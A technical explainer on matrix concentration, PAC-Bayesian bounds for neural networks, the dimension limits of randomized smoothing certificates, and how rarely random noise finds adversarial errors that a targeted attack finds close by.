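Diagonal matrices always commute. If U has independent Gaussian noise on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its norm is the largest absolute value among the h diagonal entries. Tropp's bound for this matrix is 2h · exp(−t²/(2σ²)), the same as a union bound over those entries. With h = 1,000, the mean norm is about 3.4σ and the bound on it is 3.9σ. The largest of h Gaussians grows like √(2 ln h), so no theorem that covers all matrices can drop the logarithm.

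In a full matrix, no single entry has much influence on the norm, so the logarithm is an artefact of Tropp's bound. He notes that the bound is, at worst, too large by a factor of this order.

When the noise is much stronger in a few directions than in the rest, the matrix size overstates the number of chances for a large stretch. Stanislav Minsker's *On Some Extensions of Bernstein's Inequality for Self-Adjoint Operators* (2011) replaces the matrix size with an effective rank, and *Dimension-free tail inequalities for sums of random matrices* (2011), by Daniel Hsu, Sham Kakade and Tong Zhang, replaces it with a trace. The corresponding quantity in Tropp's monograph is the intrinsic dimension, which is the trace of the variance matrix (the mean of X²) divided by that matrix's largest eigenvalue. If the variance matrix has 1,000 rows and its eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on down to 1/1,000²,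 the intrinsic dimension is only 1.64.

Using the intrinsic dimension does not help when the noise on every weight is independent and has the same variance σ². The variance matrix is then hσ² times the identity, so all its eigenvalues are equal and the intrinsic dimension is the full 2h.

### Removing the logarithm

A different approach uses the fact that most matrices do not commute. It starts from the mean trace of X²ᵖ, which the largest eigenvalue of X dominates when p is large. Here X is a sum of fixed matrices A₁, A₂, …, each multiplied by an independent Gaussian number. Expanding the power gives products of 2p of these matrices. Averaging over the Gaussians then gives a sum over all the ways of pairing the 2p positions, with the same matrix at both positions of a pair.

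Every pairing contributes equally if the matrices commute, but pairings that cross, such as first with third and second with fourth, contribute little if the matrices are far from commuting. For 20 factors there are 654,729,075 pairings, of which only 16,796 have no crossings. To single out the largest of h eigenvalues, p must be at least of order ln h. The 2p-th root of the number of all pairings is then of order √(ln h), which accounts for the spurious logarithm. The same root of the number without crossings never exceeds 2, which accounts for the true constant in 2σ√h.

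Tropp measured the effect of crossings in *Second-Order Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015). According to the textbook by Bandeira and colleagues, this reduced the general factor from the square root of the logarithm to its fourth root. The full result came from Bandeira, Boedihardjo and van Handel (2021), in *Matrix Concentration Inequalities and Free Probability*. Free probability is a theory of random quantities that do not commute, and in it the crossing terms vanish. For a symmetric Gaussian matrix X with h rows and mean zero, they proved that

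E‖X‖ ≤ 2s + C · √(sν) · (ln h)^(3/4).

Here s² is the largest eigenvalue of the variance matrix, ν² is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of X's entries, and C is a fixed constant. The logarithm now multiplies a term that is small when ν is much smaller than s. For a diagonal matrix, ν = s, so the logarithm stays, as it must. For the noise matrix U, s = σ√h and ν is about σ, so the leading term is 2σ√h, which is the correct value.

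At realistic widths the remainder still matters. The theorem gives no value for C, but if C were 1, the remainder for U at h = 1,000 would be about half the leading term. The theorem isn't needed for U, because a classical result already bounds its mean norm by 2σ√h. The new bound is useful for noise with unequal variances or correlated entries.

Brailovskaya and van Handel later extended these results to a much larger class of random matrices, as *Derandomizing Matrix Concentration Inequalities from Free Probability* (2026) describes. *Spectral Universality for Matrices with Non-Linear Correlated Entries* (2026) also limits the loss from matrix size to an added term that goes to zero as the matrices grow.

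### From weight noise to a bound on new data

PAC-Bayesian analysis uses weight noise to bound a network's error on data it has not seen. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) The user chooses a distribution over weights, called the prior, before seeing the training data. Training produces weights w, and the classifier then runs with weights w + u, where u is random noise. With probability at least 1 − α over the choice of m training examples,

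error on new data ≤ error on training data + 2√(2(KL + ln(2m/α)) / (m − 1)),

with both errors averaged over u. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of w + u is from the prior. If the prior is Gaussian noise around zero and u has the same standard deviation σ, KL is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), where ‖w‖² is the sum of all squared weights. More noise gives a smaller penalty, so the best bound uses the most noise that the network can tolerate.

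Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, worked out a tolerable level from the weights alone. Take a ReLU network with D layers of width at most h, weight matrices W₁ to W_D, and inputs of length at most B. If the noise Uᵢ in each layer has a norm of at most ‖Wᵢ‖/D, the output changes by at most

e · B · (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_D‖) · (‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_D‖/‖W_D‖).

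The noise Uᵢ in one layer changes that layer's output in proportion to ‖Uᵢ‖, and each later layer can multiply the change by at most its own norm. Because the bound must hold for every input at once, it must use the spectral norm of Uᵢ rather than the amount Uᵢ stretches a typical input.

By the matrix bound and a union bound over the D noise matrices Uᵢ, the probability that any ‖Uᵢ‖ exceeds t is at most 2Dh · exp(−t²/(2hσ²)). Setting this bound to one half gives t = σ√(2h ln(4Dh)). One half is enough because the proof can discard the harmful noise draws, which at most doubles KL + 1.

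The harmless draws must change each class score by less than γ/4, where γ is the margin, the lead that the correct class should have over every other class. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can give them all the same norm β without changing the output. The tolerable noise is then

σ = γ / (42 · D · B · β^(D−1) · √(h ln(4Dh))).

Strictly, the prior cannot depend on the trained weights, so the proof computes the bound for a grid of possible values of β and takes another union bound over the grid. This adds only a small logarithm. The final theorem concerns the original network without noise. Its error on new data exceeds the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less by at most a constant times

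√( (B²D²h · ln(Dh) · Φ + ln(Dm/α)) / (γ²m) ).

The spectral complexity Φ is the product of all the ‖Wᵢ‖², multiplied by the sum over layers of ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖². The Frobenius norm ‖Wᵢ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so each ratio in the sum lies between 1 and h.

### How large the bound is

Suppose a network has ten layers of width 1,000 and is trained on 50,000 images. Even under the very favourable assumptions that every weight matrix has spectral and Frobenius norms of 1 and that γ = B, the constants from the proof give a bound of about 1,730 on the excess error, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Replacing the matrix bound with the true size of ‖U‖ would allow 2.2 times as much noise but lower the figure only to about 780, so the logarithm accounts for very little of the bound's excessive size.

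Trained networks do much worse than this example. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, calculated the bound for VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, and extended it to networks under attack. Changing the weights also changes which attack is most damaging, so they tracked the smallest margin that any permitted attack can produce. When the weights change, this minimum moves by no more than the margin does at either the worst attack for the old weights or the worst attack for the new ones. Inputs under attack have length at most B + ε, where ε is the attack size, so the new theorem replaces B with B + ε.

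An earlier extension by Farnia and colleagues required the network's loss to have a steep slope around every input, and its bound becomes infinite without that assumption. Xiao and colleagues don't need the assumption, but their bound for ℓ∞ attacks has an extra factor of √d, where d is again the number of input coordinates. This factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images.

The table gives their results for ℓ2 attacks. The gap is the difference between the error on new data and on training data. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

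| Dataset | Gap, no attack | Bound, no attack | Gap under attack | Bound under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 9.67% | 3.23 × 10⁴ |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.21% | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 51.41% | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61% | 3.41 × 10¹¹ | 78.82% | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

All of these bounds exceed 1, which makes them trivially true, so their numerical values are uninformative. They still rank the datasets correctly and rise under attack. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the larger spectral complexity of networks trained to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, though, the bound grows 45-fold while the measured gap grows less than sixfold.

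The product of spectral norms is the term that can most easily produce such figures. If each of 19 layers can triple the length of its input, the product is about 1.2 billion. A real image is rarely stretched by the maximum amount in every layer, but the proof must assume that it is. The width, the depth and the Frobenius norms contribute further factors, as the favourable example shows.

### Refinements in 2026

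Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, avoid the matrix bound. They treat the noise in all the weights as one vector u and require the output to change by no more than the length of Au, where the matrix A describes the network's sensitivity to each direction of noise. The length of a Gaussian vector concentrates without a union bound over layers, so the factor ln(Dh) disappears.

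In the simplest version, where A is diagonal, this makes the bound worse. The vector length of an h-by-h noise matrix is its Frobenius norm, which is about σh, compared with 2σ√h for its spectral norm. The term h · ln(Dh) therefore becomes h². The new term is smaller only if ln(Dh) exceeds h, which at a width of 10 takes more than 2,200 layers, although Yi and colleagues describe the result as tighter for deep networks and looser for wide ones.

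Another version replaces h · ln(Dh) with K, the number of classes. Near any given input, only K directions of weight noise in each layer affect the K outputs, so A can omit the rest. In the favourable example with ten classes, this lowers the bound from 1,730 to about 76. However, the proof treats the output as linear in the noise and drops the remaining error, although the noise is not infinitesimal. It also takes the K directions from a single input, while the condition it has to meet covers all inputs. Because of these gaps, the version with K is a promising approximation but not yet a guarantee.

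Measuring the effect of the noise has worked better than deriving it from norms. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy numerically evaluated a PAC-Bayesian bound for networks with random weights. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is much tighter than their own and falls below 1.

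## Why is it hard to certify large images?

The formula for the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA), does not contain the dimension d, but certificates against ℓ∞ attacks still get weaker as images get larger. Their radius is smaller by a factor of √d, which is about 388 for an ImageNet photograph. This factor comes from the shape of the set of attacks, not from a union bound, so drawing more samples does not reduce it.

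### From a ball to a cube

An ℓ∞ limit of r lets the attacker change every number in the image by up to r, so the permitted attacks fill a cube. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers a ball. If the image has d numbers, the cube's corners are r√d from its centre, so the ball contains the whole cube only if r is at most R/√d. The ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p. For p between 2 and ∞, the factor √d becomes d^(1/2 − 1/p).

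| Image | d | ℓ∞ radius from an ℓ2 radius of 1 | ℓ2 radius needed for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 9.1/255 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 4.6/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 0.66/255 | 12.2 |

On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 1 does not cover an attack that changes every pixel value by one step out of 255. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) note in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that computer vision researchers have paid significant attention to attacks of 8 and 16 steps. Certifying 8 steps by norm conversion with 99% of the votes would require noise with σ = 5.2, while pixel values range only from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

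Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so noise designed for the cube of ℓ∞ attacks might do better. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similarly natural guarantees for other ℓp norms. They were right for p below 2, where Laplace noise, for example, certifies robustness to ℓ1 attacks. For p above 2, several groups proved that changing the noise cannot give such guarantees with certificates of this kind.

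### Why other noise does not help

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies noise whose d values are drawn independently from the same distribution. For a large class of such distributions, it proves that the largest certifiable ℓp radius is of order d^(1/p − 1/2) when p is above 2. For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d, the same rate as norm conversion.

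Chebyshev's inequality is enough to show why. Suppose the noise values are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ², and the base classifier returns cA if the average of the image's d numbers has risen by less than a threshold s from its value at x, and another class otherwise. The average of the d noise values has variance σ²/d. If cA has a vote share of pA, the average noise is at least s with probability 1 − pA, so by Chebyshev's inequality s is at most σ/√(d(1 − pA)).

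An attacker who adds t to every number raises the average by t. The classifier still returns cA only if the average noise is below s − t, which for t above s has a probability of at most σ²/(d(t − s)²). This is less than one half once t exceeds s + σ√(2/d), so no ℓ∞ certificate can extend beyond

(σ/√d) · (1/√(1 − pA) + √2).

A certificate computed from the vote share alone must hold for every classifier with that share, including this brightness meter, even though a real network is unlikely to behave like it. For pA = 0.99, the bracketed expression equals 11.4, compared with 2.33 for Gaussian noise with norm conversion. No other independent noise of the same variance can therefore give a radius more than five times as large, whatever the image size.

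The attack succeeds because shifts of size t in d coordinates add up to dt, while the noise values in those coordinates partly cancel and add up to only about σ√d. Averaging over coordinates helps the attacker in the same way that averaging over runs helps the defender estimate a vote share.

Correlated noise would stop this particular attack. If the defender added one random amount to all the numbers at once, it would mask a uniform change in brightness much better. But the attacker could then brighten half the numbers and darken the other half. Blum and colleagues proved that no distribution can mask all such patterns cheaply. They consider noise that protects every base classifier against ℓp attacks of size r whenever the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by more than a share s of the votes. The average squared length of such noise must be at least

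r² · d^(2 − 2/p) · (1 − s) / (800s²).

The proof starts from a single attack v. If the noise varied little along v compared with the length of v, the original and shifted noise would hardly overlap, and some classifier could tell them apart. The noise variance in that direction must therefore grow with the squared length of v. The cube of ℓ∞ attacks contains at least d/2 attacks that are at right angles to one another and about r√d long. The variances in these directions add up by Pythagoras' theorem, so the variance of nearly every coordinate must grow in proportion to d.

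On ImageNet, with r = 8/255 and s = 0.5, the formula requires noise with a root-mean-square size of at least 0.61 per coordinate. Gaussian noise would need σ = 18. The constant 800 allows a large gap between the two figures, but both grow like √d. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d is almost the best smoothing can do against ℓ∞ attacks.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) reached the same limit with a different proof, using the cotype of a normed space, which describes how fast random signed sums of vectors grow in that norm. The bound on the ℓp radius is of order 1 for p up to 2 and d^(1/p − 1/2) for larger p. It applies to certificates that use only the probabilities of the labels under noise.

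### What the 5/√d bound limits

The results so far leave ℓ2 certificates alone. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, extended them to the ℓ2 norm, for any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin. Their first bound is

R < (5/√d) · L,

where L is the distance within which a share pA of the noise falls, apart from a correction of five parts in ten million.

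Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any plane through its centre. On each side, only a few ten-millionths of the volume lies more than 5/√d times the radius from the plane. Suppose the noise is equally likely in every direction, and the base classifier returns cA only inside a ball of radius L around x, excluding the cap that lies more than 5L/√d from the centre in one direction. Almost no noisy points fall in the cap, so cA keeps its vote share of pA. Shifting the noise by 5L/√d towards the cap changes this. A noisy point can then receive the label cA only if its noise before the shift pointed away from the cap, which by symmetry happens at most half the time.

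This bound on the ℓ2 radius does not necessarily shrink as images grow, because L also depends on d. For Gaussian noise, L is about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ for images of any size. With pA = 0.99, the exact radius is 2.33σ.

The radius falls like 1/√d only if the total length of the noise stays fixed. Wu and colleagues illustrate their bound with σ = 1/√d, which keeps that length roughly fixed. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same setting for the graph that motivates its method. On an ImageNet photograph, this setting adds noise of about two thirds of a brightness level to each colour value, hundreds of times weaker than the noise researchers use. The bound therefore limits the radius for a given length of noise, and whether dimension hurts ℓ2 certificates depends on how much noise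 a network can tolerate on a large image.

### Larger images and larger noise

Cohen and colleagues argued that high-resolution images tolerate more noise, so σ can grow with the image. Suppose a classifier for 224 × 224 photographs first averages each 7 × 7 block of pixels, then passes the resulting 32 × 32 image to a network. Averaging 49 independent noise values divides their standard deviation by 7, so the classifier gets the same vote shares with σ = 1.75 on the large image as the network gets with σ = 0.25 on the small one. At 99% of the votes, the ℓ2 radius rises from 0.58 to 4.07.

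In this example the ℓ2 radius grows in proportion to √d, so both versions have the same certified ℓ∞ radius, 2.7/255, after norm conversion. Certificates therefore need not get worse with resolution, provided the task can be solved on the small image.

Real classifiers have not achieved this growth. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (Shu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with Gaussian noise, certified accuracy was 21.5% at a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and at a radius of 2.0 on ImageNet. The radius doubled, whereas the averaging argument would allow a sevenfold increase, and the corresponding ℓ∞ radius fell from 4.6/255 to 1.3/255.

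This comparison is not an entirely fair test of the argument, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of ten and Shu and colleagues used no σ above 1.0 on either dataset. But more noise lowers ordinary accuracy, which fell on ImageNet from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.0 in Cohen and colleagues' experiments. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would take about five times more noise still. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, also observe that the correct class's vote share hardly changes from one dataset to another, so the ℓ2 radius stays roughly constant and the ℓ∞ radius shrinks as images get larger.

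### The limits apply to the certificate

These theorems show that a smoothed classifier's vote share under one kind of noise is not enough to prove it robust on large images. They do not show that the classifier is fragile. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) attribute the difficulty to this shortage of information, which they measured on simple decision boundaries.

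In one example, the noise is uniform on a ball of radius r around x, and the base classifier errs only inside a cone with its tip at x. If the cone is so thin that it has no volume, the smoothed classifier is right everywhere and no attack can change its answer. But the certificate is based only on the unanimous vote inside the ball, so it must count every point outside as a possible error. Its lower bound on the vote share after an attack is therefore the fraction of the shifted ball that overlaps the original. In the dimension of an ImageNet image, a shift of just 1% of the radius leaves an overlap of about 5%. Gaussian noise has no sharp edge, so a unanimous vote would not cause this problem, but its certificate also fails to account for curved decision boundaries.

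Ettedgui and colleagues then looked for the effect in three CIFAR-10 networks that Yang and colleagues had trained. If the ordinary certificate is exact for an image under uniform noise, the correct class's vote share must fall as the noise ball gets larger. Enlarging the ball's radius by 0.05 raised the vote share for nearly half of the correctly classified images. The networks are therefore more robust on these images than the certificate guarantees, though the test does not measure by how much.

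Sampling the base classifier under more kinds of noise gives more information about it. A user can do this without reducing accuracy by keeping one distribution for smoothing and using the others only to study the base classifier. Ettedgui and colleagues proved that enough distributions bring the certificate as close as desired to the true worst case. Their proof covers the input space with a grid of small cubes and samples the network on each one. Even dividing each coordinate in two would require 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ distributions for an ImageNet photograph, a number with over 45,000 digits. Two distributions are enough if the user already knows that the boundary is a cone with its tip at x, but nobody knows this about a neural network. Ettedgui and colleagues did not build a practical certificate, because finding the worst classifier that matches many vote shares is a hard optimisation problem.

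A certificate can also use the slope of the vote share at x. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) did this in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* to certify a larger region without changing the noise. According to Li and colleagues, the improvement is small in practice and requires many samples.

### A second noise distribution

*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, a 2023 overview, found little work on remedies for the dimension problem and described two. One is the double sampling method of Li and colleagues, which estimates the correct class's vote share under the smoothing noise and again under a second distribution, usually the same noise restricted to draws shorter than some length T. The certificate then has to hold only for classifiers that match both shares.

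Suppose the vote share is 60%, but the network makes no errors on the shorter half of the noise. A half-space with a 60% share has its boundary close to x and makes errors on short noise too, so the second measurement rules out the half-space. The network's errors must all lie further away, and an attack has to move the noise a long way to reach enough of them.

This works only if the length of the noise varies. Ordinary Gaussian noise on an ImageNet photograph has a squared length that varies by about 0.4%, so "short" draws are hardly shorter than the rest. Li and colleagues use a generalised Gaussian distribution, whose density is proportional to

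‖ε‖^(−2k) · exp(−‖ε‖² / (2σ′²)),

with k slightly below d/2 and σ′ chosen to keep the average squared length at σ²d. With their ImageNet setting, the squared length has a standard deviation of half its mean.

Their theorem assumes that the network makes no errors on a fixed fraction of Gaussian noise vectors, the shortest ones. For large enough d, double sampling then certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.02σ, which does not depend on the image's size. For an ImageNet photograph, 0.02σ√d is 7.8σ, about twice the largest radius the ordinary certificate can give with 100,000 samples.

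Sampling cannot establish the assumption. Even if 50,000 short noise draws all give the correct class, the lower confidence bound at a failure probability of 0.0005 is 0.99985. The certificate must therefore allow for errors on the remaining 0.015% of short draws, placed wherever they would most help an attacker. In simulations, Li and colleagues found that this small allowance quickly suppresses the radius's growth with √d, although the radius stays larger than the ordinary one.

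In Li and colleagues' experiments, each method used 100,000 samples per image, which double sampling split equally between its two distributions. For networks trained on noisy images, double sampling raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 compared with the ordinary certificate using the same generalised noise. Accuracy rose from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet, from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.5% to 34.1% on MNIST. Li and colleagues acknowledge that combining ordinary Gaussian noise and the ordinary certificate with a strong training method does as well or slightly better.

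Shu and colleagues tried to improve the noise by replacing the exponent 2 in exp(−‖ε‖²/(2σ′²)) with another number η. If the network never errs when the noise vector is short, exponents below 2 give a better constant than 0.02 in nearly all the cases they computed. On real networks, however, larger exponents did better. All the results in the table use double sampling on ImageNet.

| Noise | Certified at radius 1.0 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
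|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised, η = 0.5 | 26.3% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Generalised, η = 2 (Li and colleagues) | 35.2% | 18.8% | 6.1% |
| Generalised, η = 8 | 36.8% | 20.7% | 10.1% |
| Ordinary Gaussian | 38.0% | 21.5% | 11.4% |

The largest gain from changing the exponent was 6.4 percentage points, at radius 3.25. But ordinary Gaussian noise beats every generalised version in the table, even though Li and colleagues proved that it cannot give a radius that grows like √d. Shu and colleagues explain the reversal by the failure of the assumption that networks make no errors on short noise, since real networks make some. They expect the results to approach the Gaussian ones as η increases further, but not to overtake them.

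The exponent η hardly matters for noise without the factor ‖ε‖^(−2k). Raising η from 1 to 8 changed certified accuracy on ImageNet by less than one percentage point at every radius. In high dimensions, nearly all the mass of each of these distributions lies at a distance of about σ√d, spread equally over all directions, so the distributions are almost identical.

### Splitting or projecting the image

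Xia and colleagues reduce the dimension by dividing a photograph into two smaller images, each with half of the pixels from every 2 × 2 block. A separate classifier votes on noisy copies of each half, and the smoothed classifier adds the two vote shares for each class. If the correct class has shares p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

R = (σ/√2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The attacker can overturn the result only if the lengths of the changes to the two halves add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The halves do not overlap, so the length of the whole attack is the square root of the sum of the two squared lengths. For a given sum, this is smallest when the two lengths are equal, which produces the factor 1/√2.

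The method relies on each half still showing what the photograph contains, which is plausible because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. If both halves get 99% of the votes, the radius is 3.29σ, which is √2 times the 2.33σ from a 99% vote on the whole image. Xia and colleagues present this advantage as an improvement to Wu and colleagues' bound, making it proportional to 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are how many numbers each half contains. These terms again multiply the length of the noise, which is shorter in each half than in the whole image. For equal halves and a fixed σ, the bound rises by the same factor of √2, from 5σ to 7.1σ.

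When neighbouring pixels are identical, ordinary smoothing can get the same factor by using stronger noise. A classifier for the whole image can average the pixels in pairs, which divides the noise by √2. At a noise level of √2σ, the averaged image is statistically identical to one half at σ, so the top class also gets 99% of the votes and the radius is also 3.29σ. Any practical advantage of splitting must therefore come from how real networks learn from noisy images. Xia and colleagues report that splitting raised accuracy and certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when they combined it with existing training methods.

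Projected smoothing, which Samuel Pfrommer and colleagues proposed in 2023, projects the image onto a space with fewer dimensions and then adds noise there. It assumes that natural images vary mainly in a limited number of directions, so projecting them loses little useful content. The projection removes any part of an attack that lies outside the smaller space, however large, so the certified region extends far beyond a ball in the directions that the projection removes.

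Xia and colleagues describe the gain as a better lower bound on the certified volume. In high dimensions, volume makes small gains in radius look large. In a space with as many dimensions as an ImageNet photograph, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 10⁶⁵⁰. An attacker, however, looks for the shortest successful change, and the projection does not weaken an attack that stays inside the smaller space.

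### Noise that depends on the input

Some images tolerate more noise than others, so σ could be chosen separately for each image. The radius formula would then no longer apply directly, because it assumes that the attacked image receives noise with the same σ as the original, and an attack that changes the input can also change σ.

Peter Súkeník and colleagues proved that this approach also suffers from high dimension, as Xia and colleagues note. The reason is again that the length of Gaussian noise hardly varies. On an ImageNet photograph it is about 388σ, with a standard deviation of 0.7σ. A base classifier could return cA exactly when the noise is shorter than a threshold, chosen so that cA gets 99% of the votes. If σ then increases by 1%, the typical length grows by 3.9σ and almost every draw is too long. The vote share for cA falls from 99% to about 0.1%, although the attacker has not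 moved the centre of the noise.

On a CIFAR-10 image, the same 1% increase would lower the share only to 94%. The share falls to one half when σ increases by 3% on CIFAR-10 and by 0.4% on ImageNet. A certificate based on the vote share therefore has to keep σ almost constant over the certified ball, and the larger the image, the less σ can adapt to it.

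## What does surviving random noise say about the worst case?

Many users run the original network once per input instead of taking a vote, so for them repeated noisy runs test the network but don't defend it. Suppose the network classifies an image x correctly under all n random perturbations tried. By the argument that limits the certified radius, the share of perturbations that cause an error is at most 1 − α^(1/n), or about ln(1/α)/n, with confidence 1 − α. After 10,000 runs without an error, that share is below 0.07% at α = 0.001, whatever the size of the input.

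### Verifying a probability

Researchers use statistical verification to seek bounds of this kind. In 2021, Teodora Baluta and colleagues published a method that tests whether a network errs on less than a chosen share of perturbations. It stops sampling once the answer is clear, much as the adaptive certificates do when estimating vote shares.

Plain sampling becomes impractical when errors are very rare. Showing that their share is below one in a billion takes 6.9 billion runs without an error. In 2018 Stefan Webb and colleagues proposed estimating such small probabilities in stages. Their method keeps the samples that came closest to causing an error, moves them at random, repeats these steps, and multiplies the shares kept at each stage. Nine stages that each keep a tenth of the samples are enough to reach one in a billion. Later samples are not independent because they descend from earlier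 survivors, so Hoeffding's inequality gives no confidence bound for the product.

Alexander Robey and colleagues applied the same idea to training in 2022. They train a network to be right on all but a small, preset fraction of perturbations, a property they call probabilistic robustness, rather than for the worst case.

The probability of a safe output can also be computed without a confidence bound. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use regression trees to divide the input space into regions, and look for regions that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe regions is a lower limit on the chance of a safe output, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe regions is an upper limit. This range is guaranteed because sampling only helps to locate the boundary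 between safe and unsafe regions.

A third group of methods starts from worst-case verification. Linear relaxation encloses each nonlinear step of a network between two straight lines and carries the resulting limits through the layers, but these limits are often too loose to be useful. PROVEN combines the limits with concentration inequalities to bound the output under random perturbations. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses samples to tighten the limits inside the network and analyses how far the samples may have underestimated the true range.

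Except in worst-case verification, someone has to choose the distribution of the perturbations, and this choice can greatly change the resulting probability. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of the risk when that distribution is unknown, but an attacker does not draw perturbations from any distribution.

### Rare errors can be close

Suppose a network's decision boundary is flat and lies 0.1 from an ImageNet photograph. If perturbations are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 around the photograph, the chance that a draw crosses the boundary is below 10⁻³²⁰, so no practical amount of sampling will find an error. Yet an attack aimed straight at the boundary succeeds with a perturbation about a tenth as long as a typical draw.

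Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) observed this with a trained network in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. The network had to identify which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, each input lay on. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, half from each sphere. Its error rate on the inner sphere was therefore below seven in ten million at α = 0.001. They then attacked the network by moving points along their own sphere, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

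Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, described by 500 coefficients. The network classifies every point correctly if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, at least 325 were outside this range, but the network again made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can move the point towards the axes where the coefficients are wrong. With 50 million training points, the same kind of network learned all 500 coefficients correctly and had no adversarial examples.

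### The √d gap

For a linear classifier with d-dimensional inputs, a random perturbation must typically be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial one to reach the decision boundary. Let the boundary lie at distance r from x, and let w be the unit vector pointing straight at it. The shortest attack moves x by r along w. A step of length t in another unit direction v brings x closer to the boundary by only t · wᵀv. The squared components of v add up to 1, so for a random v each has a mean of 1/d, and wᵀv, the component along w, is typically about 1/√d in size. The random step must therefore have length about r√d to reach the boundary.

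For an ImageNet photograph, √d is 388. The typical factor is somewhat larger because √d · wᵀv is nearly a standard Gaussian variable, whose median absolute value is 0.67. The median length is therefore about 1.5r√d, or 575 times the length of the shortest attack.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) established this distinction between random and adversarial noise for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to curved boundaries and to attackers who can choose any perturbation in a random m-dimensional subspace. The component of w in such a subspace has length about √(m/d), so the shortest successful attack there has length about r√(d/m). An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times as long as the shortest attack overall,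 which may still be too small to see. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) covered correlated Gaussian noise and noise drawn from ℓp balls.

The 2016 paper tested the formula r√(d/m) on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. For subspaces with a hundredth to a quarter of the dimensions, the average measured distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. The comparison did not include single random directions, for which the theory allows the widest spread.

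The theorem for curved boundaries requires them to be almost flat. At a hundredth of the dimensions, balls with a radius of about 500r must fit against the boundary on both sides. Curvature is difficult to measure in so many dimensions, so the paper shows two-dimensional slices of the boundary. These look nearly flat except where three classes meet.

The subspace does not have to be random. In one demonstration, the attacker could use only shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". A combination of these, too faint to see, made the network classify an image as a pineapple.

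### From an error rate to a distance

For a linear classifier, the certified radius is the true distance to the boundary, so if the classifier errs on a share μ of noisy copies of x, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) from x. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, which puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. The typical length of the noise is 0.17 in three dimensions, 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image, and about 39, or 167 times the distance to the nearest error, for a 224-by-224 colour photograph.

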